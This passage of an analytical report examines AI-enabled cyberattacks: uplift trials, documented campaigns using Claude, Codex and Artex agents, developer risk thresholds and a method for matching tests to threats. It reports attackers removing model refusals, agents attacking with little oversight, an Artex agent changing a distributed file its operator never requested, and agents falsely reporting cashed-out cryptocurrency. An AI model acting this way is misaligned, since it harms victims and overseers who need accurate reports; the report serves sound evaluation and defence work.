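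Defenders can also react. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 88% to about 36%. But an agent that keeps notes may learn from its failures, making later attempts more likely to succeed.

An opportunist can avoid some of these problems by attacking 20 companies once each, since a failure at one probably won't alert the next. Even then the results may be linked, because the companies may use the same software and install the same security update. A state team that wants files from one ministry has far more money, but it may get only one attempt before the defenders notice. The 88% figure could therefore be more realistic for the opportunist than for the state team.

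The number of attackers matters in the same way. RAND notes that its estimates are for a single operation, and that at least one success is more likely across many operations.

### What else resources buy

Money also pays for longer attempts, which often succeeded where shorter ones failed in AISI's token experiments. Zhang argues that tests with small budgets may systematically underestimate well-funded actors. But some difficult attacks are now cheap enough for almost anyone. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so $1,000 would pay for five. AISI ran that test with the model's safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do, so access to an unrestricted model may be a greater obstacle to such an attack than money.

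A state's budget for one operation can understate its resources. RAND cites an estimate that an exploit for running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it, so its next attack costs far less. A model that finds such exploits cheaply may therefore make more difference to attackers without a stockpile.

Skilled attackers can also build a better scaffold, which seems to matter most with weaker models. In Doria and colleagues' experiments, giving models a program's code in a more informative form substantially improved the performance of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, but made no significant difference to the leading models. An attacker who can afford only a weaker model may be able to partly compensate by building a good scaffold or getting one from somebody else.

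Another option is fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which can teach a model new skills or weaken its tendency to refuse. Zhang puts a dedicated chip cluster for fine-tuning in his $50,000 to $1 million tier, and each high-end chip costs about $40,000 to buy. Renting chips for a short job could cost much less. Skill is more of a barrier, since Zhang puts altering a model's weights in the fourth of his five tiers of technical sophistication.

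A novice doesn't need the skill to remove a model's refusals if someone else has already done it. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall them or monitor how people use them. One expert can remove the refusals and share the altered version with thousands of people. A profile based only on a person's own skills may therefore underestimate what they can do with an altered model they downloaded.

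Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models lag six months to a year behind the best closed ones. The gap may already be small in reverse engineering, where Doria and colleagues found that the open-weight Kimi K3 was among the models competitive with the top human group. But Kimi K3 needs large-scale computing hardware, and the two models they tested that can run on a single graphics chip performed less consistently. A novice who downloads Kimi K3 would probably have to rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model, and that company could still monitor what he does or cut him off.

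## What do real attacks show about how much the human still does?

Most evidence about real attacks comes from AI developers, who can see what their customers ask for, and from files that some attackers leave where investigators can find them. These records show people who really wanted to break in, which no trial with volunteers can do. But a developer can't see what attackers do with other companies' models, and the attackers who expose their files may be more careless than most.

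### 832 banned accounts

The largest collection of cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

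Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Two-thirds (560) used it to write malicious software, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network). Cisco Talos, a security vendor's research group, also found attackers using AI to develop malicious software, based on prompt logs recovered from their machines. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI developer's own records.

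In the second half of the year, attackers used Claude somewhat more inside networks they had already entered. Its use for finding valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study by Guru and colleagues, presents this shift as one of its main conclusions. In the study, Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and report that early-stage work dominated throughout the year.

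The rise in risk scores needs similar caution. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score fairly high without a known victim. Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed. The jump from 33% to 56% may also reflect a modest change in the scores themselves. The average score was 46.8, and the cutoff between low and medium risk was probably close to that, so many accounts would have scored near the cutoff. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would produce the whole jump. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it.

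Anthropic also chose the sample and devised the score. It included only banned accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, so we can't infer from the study how common each kind of attacker is, even among Claude's users.

### Is scaffolding the mark of a dangerous attacker?

The least skilled attackers in the study used Claude for about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20. Anthropic takes this small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work that unskilled attackers couldn't do themselves. That is plausible, but the count covers only the techniques people used Claude for, so an expert who knows 40 techniques and delegates 20 gets the same count as someone who depends on Claude for all 20.

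Skill was also a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The choice of software was an even weaker guide. About 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, and their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of attackers who used only the chat window.

Anthropic argues that the scaffold is a more lasting sign of higher-risk attackers, because it lets a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. Its main example is a group it calls GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used, but received the maximum score of 100 because of how its system combined them.

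The argument makes sense, but it rests heavily on that one case. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this kind of automation, so the data on the 832 accounts don't measure it systematically. A sophisticated scaffold also may not remain good evidence of a sophisticated user for long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published three months later, reports that public attack frameworks now reproduce much of the same scaffolding for anyone who downloads them.

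### Who did what in four cases

Four cases show the division of work in more detail. One involves GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful of them.

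In the second case, from June 2026, a lone attacker breached at least 14 companies. He ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner copied the attacker's files and gave them to security researchers, who found records of more than 1,000 sessions and described the case in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

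Late in 2026, Google reported finding exploit_agent, a program that looks for weaknesses in popular web software and attacks them automatically, on an exposed server. At about the same time, the security company Check Point published a study of Artex, a tool that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. It was meant for authorised testing, but criminals have adopted it. IT-Online reports that ten badly configured copies exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' actions.

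Check Point and Google sell security services, so they benefit from alarm about autonomous attacks. Anthropic and Google sell AI models and have reason to show that they catch misuse. These companies' counts of messages or stolen files deserve more weight than slogans such as Google's "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

| Case | Chose targets | Planned | Executed | Checked results | Known outcome |
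|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | AI, with people approving major steps | Mostly AI | People | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
| 14-company attacker | Apparently the attacker | Mostly AI, from vague instructions | AI | Mostly AI | At least 14 breaches, no evidence of earnings |
| exploit_agent | Unclear, but the operator seems to have favoured French websites | Program | Program | Not reported | Stolen data on the server, with no proven link to the program's exploits |
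| Artex, cryptocurrency | Operator, at first | AI | AI | AI, sometimes wrongly | Serious weaknesses found, $0 earned |
| Artex, certificates | Operator chose the type of business | AI | AI | AI, with the operator asking about progress | More than 300 certificates stolen, three usable |

### The decisions people kept

In the GTG-1002 campaign, AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People entered the targets and then approved the main steps: exploiting a weakness, using stolen login details to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take.

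In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes on it. If each task needs ten minutes of a person's attention in four hours, one person could in theory supervise 24 of them at once. This estimate leaves out the work of building the system, which took skill and isn't covered in the examples.

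Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes AI as making a skilled team faster and more effective. In late 2025, Irregular thought models still lacked the reliability and strategic sense for fully autonomous campaigns. The Artex campaigns have since shown agents working for long periods with almost no human direction, though with mixed results.

Human involvement varied widely in Anthropic's newer cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026. Some attackers used Claude for conversation and coding. A Russian espionage group had it run commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. Other attackers left groups of agents to work against several victims for hours or days. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic warns that it selected these cases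 because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical.

An agent can even choose the victim. In the Artex cryptocurrency campaign, an operator told agents to steal from hundreds of targets. While pursuing one wallet, an agent found exposed login details that let it change files a cryptocurrency service distributed to its users. It changed a file, an attack the operator had not planned or asked for. The original file was later back in place, and Check Point found no evidence that the operator profited.

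### Uplift by delegation

The 14-company attacker's use of AI combined autonomous use and human uplift, which evaluators usually test separately. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had access and collected the data. With its help, the attacker achieved things he apparently couldn't have done alone.

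This is uplift by delegation, in which a person can achieve more because an agent does the work, even if the person learns nothing. RAND's retest suggested that this was possible on practice challenges. The OALABS logs show it happening in attacks on real companies that used models at least one generation behind the best available.

The evidence that this attacker was unskilled is fairly good but indirect. His vague instructions prove little by themselves, since an expert in a hurry might give a capable agent the same ones. He made more revealing mistakes when he asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. But a skilled hacker could also be this careless about hiding his identity.

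Nobody knows how many companies he would have breached without AI, so the case can't be used to measure uplift. His success rate can't be calculated from the fourteen breaches either, because the published accounts don't say how many companies he tried to attack. Safeguards seem to have hindered him very little. OALABS counted ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, in more than 1,000 sessions.

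Anthropic's September report describes a more ambitious case of one person delegating a team's work. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used several agents to target European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. It presents the case as evidence that AI turns low-level activists into advanced attackers. The operation was large for one person, but the report gives no independent measure of the attacker's skill before using Claude.

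Delegation can help skilled attackers too, mainly by saving time. According to CyberInsider, Google's earlier quarterly report described a criminal who used a group of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. We can't tell from the speed alone whether the criminal could have built the same operation by hand in a few weeks. If so, the agents provided only throughput uplift; otherwise, they provided capability uplift as well.

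### False reports of success

An unskilled person who delegates an attack may be unable to tell whether it worked. Even GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims carefully, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The Artex cryptocurrency campaign shows what can happen without that checking. After the operator set the initial goals, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 objectives without further instructions. They recorded 230 findings, including exposed databases and flaws that let them run commands on other people's machines. The attacker earned nothing. Some agents reported cashing out cryptocurrency because a server had returned a "success" message, but the attacker's wallet had no transactions.

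The agents checked their results much better in the other Artex campaign. Its operator wanted certificates for signing iPhone apps, which he could resell. Two copies of Artex worked in parallel against ten businesses for about two weeks, while the operator mostly asked questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents obtained more than 300 certificates, tested whether each one was usable, and found only three that were.

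Agents in both campaigns had a simple way to test whether they had succeeded. In one, they could check whether a certificate was valid. In the cryptocurrency campaign, they could have checked whether money had reached the wallet, but some relied on the wrong sign of success. A more careful operator or a better scaffold could probably correct that, so it would be unwise to treat this weakness as lasting protection.

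Failure was also cheap enough that an attacker could afford to fail many more times. Check Point estimates that the certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens and cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 for each usable certificate. The cryptocurrency campaign used 167.5 million tokens, which would have cost only $3 to $7 at the same average price per token.

Google expects attackers to put up with such failures. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at its threat intelligence group, told Information Age that the wider reach of automated campaigns would probably make up for their lower success rates. Google also found that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. That may matter little to a criminal who attacks thousands of neglected websites, but it would be a serious drawback for a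 spy who needs to stay inside one ministry for months.

The Artex results come from a small and unusual sample. Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, but could see inside only the ten whose operators had misconfigured them. Some of the others may belong to people doing authorised tests. Activity on these ten would be largely absent from Anthropic's records, because most used Chinese models and only three had American models configured. By contrast, the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

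### Did exploit_agent attack without a human?

Google describes exploit_agent as part of the first activity it has found in which attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses with no human in the loop. The program examines security updates to work out which flaws they fix, then attacks websites that haven't installed them. This is a narrower task than finding unknown flaws, because the update provides a clue, but it is still dangerous because many organisations are slow to install updates.

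The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for continuing an attack after a break-in. However, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't publish the number of victims or show that an exploit written by the program had led to the data theft. Vanderlee went further, telling Information Age that it was the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating the whole process of gaining access to organisations.

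Google's published findings are good evidence that someone built a program to attack without asking for approval, and that the same server was involved in real thefts. They are weaker evidence that the program carried out those thefts by itself. The operator could have stolen the data by hand, or used the program on only some victims. Google could settle much of this by publishing how many attacks the program attempted, how many succeeded, and what the operator did in between.

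The success rate matters because many AI-written exploits don't work. After security updates for PHP, a programming language used by many websites, came out in October 2026, hundreds of broken exploit demonstrations appeared. Google thinks AI probably produced them. A program that launches its own exploits without a human checking them first may therefore spend much of its time on attacks that can't succeed.

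### Serious attacks under human control

A more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes", and reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it investigated. A skilled attacker who uses Claude only for particular tasks may choose a more valuable target and know better what to do with the stolen data.

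Agents can still do great damage when the target is valuable enough. In one case, they did nearly all the work for a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. The attacker broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. The provider's position contributed as much to the scale of the theft as the agents' independence did, because one break-in gave access to all those customers' data.

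## Which kind of test do developers' risk thresholds call for?

Large AI developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger protections. A threshold about the help a model gives people seems to call for an uplift trial, while one about attacks without human involvement calls for tests of agents. Few thresholds are that simple, because some cover both kinds of use and many leave evaluators to decide who the attacker is and how much help is too much.

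A developer could instead set a limit on training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the estimated risk of harm, which is more relevant but very hard to estimate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), capability thresholds are the most common choice for cyber risk. In January 2026, six of the Forum's member companies had these thresholds:

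| Company | What the model would have to do | Kind of use | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give material help, beyond public research and tools, with finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Help to a person, including automation | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both | None named |
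| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to a person | None named |
| Meta | Compromise a well-protected corporate network automatically; find and exploit critical zero-days automatically; or enable widespread fraud | Mostly autonomous | None named |
| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Help to a person | Low-to-medium skilled |
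| Microsoft, Critical | Give meaningful help with exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable novel attacks on hardened targets | Help to a person | Low-skilled for the first; expert and well-resourced for the second |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them | Mostly autonomous | None named |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit new flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or attack hardened targets in novel ways from only a high-level goal | Autonomous | None named |

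Anthropic and Meta issued new policies in spring 2026, so their current wording may differ. Meta's new policy uses human experts as the baseline. The relevant criterion is whether the model makes it much cheaper or faster to find vulnerabilities that would take expert teams, on average, a month or more to find. An evaluator could test that by comparing an agent's time and costs with those of professionals, without recruiting novices.

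### Help, automation or both

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two kinds of threshold, one for models that significantly help people with limited expertise and one for models that carry out complete attacks without human intervention. It also concludes that almost all current thresholds focus on uplift. The threshold wordings it collected only partly support this conclusion, because OpenAI's thresholds and two of Meta's three describe what a model can do by itself.

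Amazon comes closest to specifying an uplift trial. Its threshold identifies the participants (people with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking), the control group's tools (whatever is publicly available) and the outcome (finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities). But it also mentions automation, so the participants would need agents as well as a chatbot. A trial that gave them only a chatbot, as RAND's did, would miss part of what Amazon is worried about.

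A threshold for human uplift can therefore also cover autonomous attacks. For example, if a beginner could tell an agent to break into a power company and the agent did it, this uplift by delegation would probably meet Microsoft's Critical threshold.

A threshold based on autonomy is less likely to catch a model that helps human attackers, because even a very helpful model might never complete an attack alone. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this objection to OpenAI's High threshold, pointing out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

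The objection is a good one, though the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) might still cover such a model. It concerns the removal of bottlenecks, "including" by automation, so other ways of removing them could presumably count. OpenAI later explained that it considers a model High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second criterion covers help to a person, but an evaluator who read only the threshold might not test for it.

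Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to test directly because it concerns expected harm. Even a perfect trial would measure only how much more often people succeed with the model. The evaluator would still need to know how many people would try and how much damage each success would do. Hacking puzzles and cyber ranges are of little use for testing Meta's fraud threshold, because scams can cause widespread economic damage without anyone breaking into a network.

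No company in the table puts a number on "material", "meaningful" or "significant" help. RAND estimated that AI raised novices' success on its easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points. Evaluators could disagree about whether that increase is material, because the chain was easy and the estimate uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement and that this makes companies difficult to compare. A developer could reduce the problem by choosing a figure before the trial, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

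### How policies describe the attacker

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang surveyed the policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of an attacker. The most detailed description of a cyberattacker came from the AI company Magic. Its 2024 policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

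This undergraduate doesn't fully match any of RAND's five levels of attacker, because they have the money and time of a ten-person professional team but only one person's labour and a student's skills. Evaluators can still use the description to decide how many resources to allow in a test. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

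Nobody is likely to run a trial that follows Magic's description literally. Under the assumptions used earlier for RAND's trial, detecting an 18-point uplift takes 99 people per group. If each student in the AI group spent $1 million on computing, that group's computing would cost $99 million, and every student in the trial would have to work on the attack for three months. Evaluators would have to test with smaller budgets and extrapolate, which Microsoft's policy recommends when attackers have more resources than the testers. AISI's experiments with token limits suggest that such estimates can easily be too low.

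Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI do not describe a cyber attacker. Most other developers use short labels. Microsoft refers to "low-skilled" actors without defining their skill level, OpenAI mentions "professional hackers", and the Emirati company G42 refers to "a determined actor". Anthropic does describe attackers for chemical and biological weapons, as people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

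A threshold for autonomous attacks still needs to specify an attacker. Even if the model does all the work, somebody has to pay for the agent, choose its scaffold and decide how long it may run. If a model can break into a hardened network for $100,000, a criminal gang could afford the attack but most teenagers couldn't. If a policy doesn't mention money or time, two evaluators could test the same model against the same threshold and reasonably disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

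Zhang makes a related criticism of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all say they want their tests to reflect realistic attackers. OpenAI, for instance, aims to match the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Zhang argues that nobody can check whether the tests are realistic without knowing which attackers the developer has in mind. He also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly haven't published any descriptions of attackers.

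A more detailed description can also make a threshold too narrow. Amazon's threshold covers people with moderate skills, but a model might give much more help to complete beginners or government hackers. The Frontier Model Forum finds that policies generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical threshold is an exception. Developers could avoid this trade-off between detail and coverage by describing several types of attacker and setting a threshold for each.

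### The evidence developers publish

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base decisions on several kinds of evaluation, because a single result rarely shows whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends checking whether the model is significantly better than existing tools at five tasks that limit attackers:

- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
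- gaining higher privileges in a system
- carrying out an autonomous attack on a hardened target

For the middle three tasks, the Forum would count either assisting with the task or doing it autonomously. The two need different evidence, because an agent that fails to find a zero-day alone might still help a skilled person find one.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model at three stages. They test it before adding safeguards to find the most it can do, again with safeguards to see how much they reduce the danger, and once more close to release because late training can change the model. Judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold mainly requires the first test. The second is more relevant to what an ordinary customer could do.

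The Forum recommends controlled trials, among other methods, but developers and researchers have published very few. Its list of public cyber evaluations contains 43 different works from 2023 to 2025, only two of which are marked as including an uplift study. Both concern Meta's Llama 3 models and probably report the same experiment, the before-and-after study of 62 employees. The list isn't comprehensive, and RAND published its trial after the Forum's report. Still, four of the six companies in the table worded their thresholds at least partly in terms of help to people, while nearly all the public evidence came from testing models on their own.

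Amazon's threshold, for example, describes a comparison between moderately skilled people who have the model and similar people who have only public tools. The three methods that the Frontier Model Forum lists for Amazon's evaluation of its model Nova 2.0 Lite do not make this comparison. They are capture-the-flag exercises, a benchmark of practical tasks and a benchmark of security knowledge.

These tests can still help Amazon decide whether a model has crossed its threshold. If a model knows little about security and fails simple puzzles, it probably won't help an undergraduate discover valuable new vulnerabilities. High scores would be harder to interpret, because the answers to knowledge questions may be easy to find online and the puzzles contain planted flaws, so Amazon would need further tests before concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

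### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold matches the evidence better. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra its first Critical model.

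A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention", or if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets. Neither condition requires evidence about how much the model helps people.

Some of OpenAI's evidence came from automated benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled and exploited a different one.

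OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. This is stronger evidence of skill, but most of the tasks still started from a flaw somebody else had found.

The tests most relevant to the first condition had no such starting point. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. Unlike participants in an uplift trial, the experts could only supervise Astra for safety and check its results, and they weren't allowed to offer ideas or influence its research.

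In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to develop an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. In the browser test, it succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

So a person played a small part in the browser result. The experts noticed the missing protections and gave Astra a new task, though they didn't tell it how to get past them. An unskilled attacker might have tried the first exploit on a real target and not understood why it failed. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by starting with the official version. That probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since Astra did all the technical work in both stages.

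The word "hardened" causes more difficulty. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest category, and the browser Irregular used had one of its main protections switched off.

OpenAI's own tests may have gone further because the company gave Astra more resources. It used the model's highest reasoning setting, internet access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened". The Frontier Model Forum had warned months earlier that companies didn't agree on what counts as state-of-the-art security. OpenAI sensibly withheld the names and settings of its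 targets to protect people who use them, so outsiders can't check how hardened the targets were.

The evidence is strong that Astra can find and exploit new flaws with almost no human direction, but weaker that it can do so in "many" hardened, critical systems. For a decision about safeguards, OpenAI was still probably right to apply the higher rating. If that rating was too cautious, some legitimate users faced extra restrictions, but too low a rating could have given attackers the exploits Astra can produce.

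OpenAI published less evidence for the second condition, a complete attack from a high-level goal. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. AISI's Zero Energy results, which came three months after the designation, fit this condition better, although the agents started inside the network.

OpenAI later gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The article doesn't report how much of the work people did, so the figure is better evidence that the model is useful to experts than that it meets a threshold for acting without human intervention.

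### Different thresholds within one company

OpenAI has built its cyber thresholds mostly around automation but has treated human uplift as important in biology. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns meaningful help for novices, and OpenAI cites earlier uplift studies in real laboratories as part of its evidence, alongside tests of Astra's knowledge.

The difference makes sense because a model can carry out a cyberattack through a computer, but somebody has to do the physical work in a laboratory. A threshold about autonomy also covers attacks nobody asked for, such as the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and an uplift trial would provide little evidence about such actions.

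Because it focuses on autonomy, though, Astra's rating doesn't show whether a novice gains more from the model than a professional does, or whether either gains much more than they would from an older model. OpenAI would need that information to decide, for example, whether restricting access for new customers would prevent more harm than restricting it for experienced security researchers.

### What the law adds

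Some of these policies now have a legal role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. Zhang observes that governments have mostly enforced transparency about misuse risks and rarely prescribed particular technical measures. Publishing a policy makes it easier to hold a developer to its thresholds, but it doesn't make vague thresholds more precise.

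Developers may also have to test earlier. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. By November, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. Developers can repeat agent tests at each stage, but a trial like RAND's is too slow for deciding whether employees may start using a new model next week.

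<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the research pages held nothing on Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy and enablement levels or the reasons for changing them, on Amazon's Nova Premier evaluation, or on what the EU code asks of evaluators in detail. The section omits these; Nova 2.0 Lite stands in for Nova Premier. The threshold table uses January 2026 wordings, and only OpenAI's Critical wording was confirmed in a later document. -->

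## How should a test be matched to a threat?

Most capability thresholds don't specify which test evaluators should run. Two published methods supply much of a procedure for choosing one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from a claim that a model is safe and works down to tests that could support it. Rodriguez and colleagues start from real attacks and look for the steps where AI could reduce the resources an attacker needs. Combining the two methods gives an eight-step procedure, which this table applies to two invented attackers.

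| Step | Novice extortionist | State team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the scenario | Steal a small accountancy firm's client files and demand payment | Read a foreign ministry's email for months without anyone noticing |
| 2. Name the actor | One office worker with no hacking knowledge, $1,000 and a few weeks | 100 specialists with $10 million and a year |
| 3. Find the bottleneck | Getting into the network at all | Preparing new tools and staying hidden |
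| 4. Choose a proxy task | Small networks with common flaws | A hardened network with active defenders |
| 5. Choose the setting | An agent alone, then novices using the agent | An agent that experts supervise |
| 6. Set the budget and safeguards | $1,000 for all attempts; the public product with safeguards on | Several large budgets; an open-weight model with its refusals removed |
| 7. Choose the baseline | Novices with a search engine and free tools | The same experts with the tools and models they already have |
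| 8. State what each result would show | The success rate that would count as material uplift | The saving in expert time that would count |

The order matters because each choice depends on the ones before it. An evaluator who starts with a convenient benchmark then has to guess which attacker the score applies to.

### The scenario and the actor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Goemans and colleagues offer a template for an argument from inability, which is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk, even with no safeguards. They divide that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. They also list "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

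Each scenario in the template is called a risk model and consists of a threat actor, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the target were a small shop, the same analyst would need much less help, and evaluators would need an easier test.

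Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that an AI model unable to help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves work when a model fails at everything, but it is risky when the attacker's own skill matters. A model that makes too many mistakes for the extortionist may still save weeks for the state team, whose experts can spot them. Evidence that the model is safe in the extortion scenario is therefore not enough for the state team scenario.

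Describing the actor in detail also helps evaluators design the test. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang suggests a design choice for each of his six attributes. To represent an organised group, for example, evaluators could hold several sessions and divide the work among participants. To represent an actor who already knows the subject, they could break off parts of the task and give the model what that actor would know. Otherwise the model might fail at a step the actor can do without help. For the extortionist, the prompt should contain only what a beginner would know.

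### The bottleneck

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber danger from advanced AI is that it makes far easier the steps of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. Those steps have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Tests should therefore concentrate on them.

To find the expensive steps in an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed that a typical Google security specialist would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the estimated working days into money at $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

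| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

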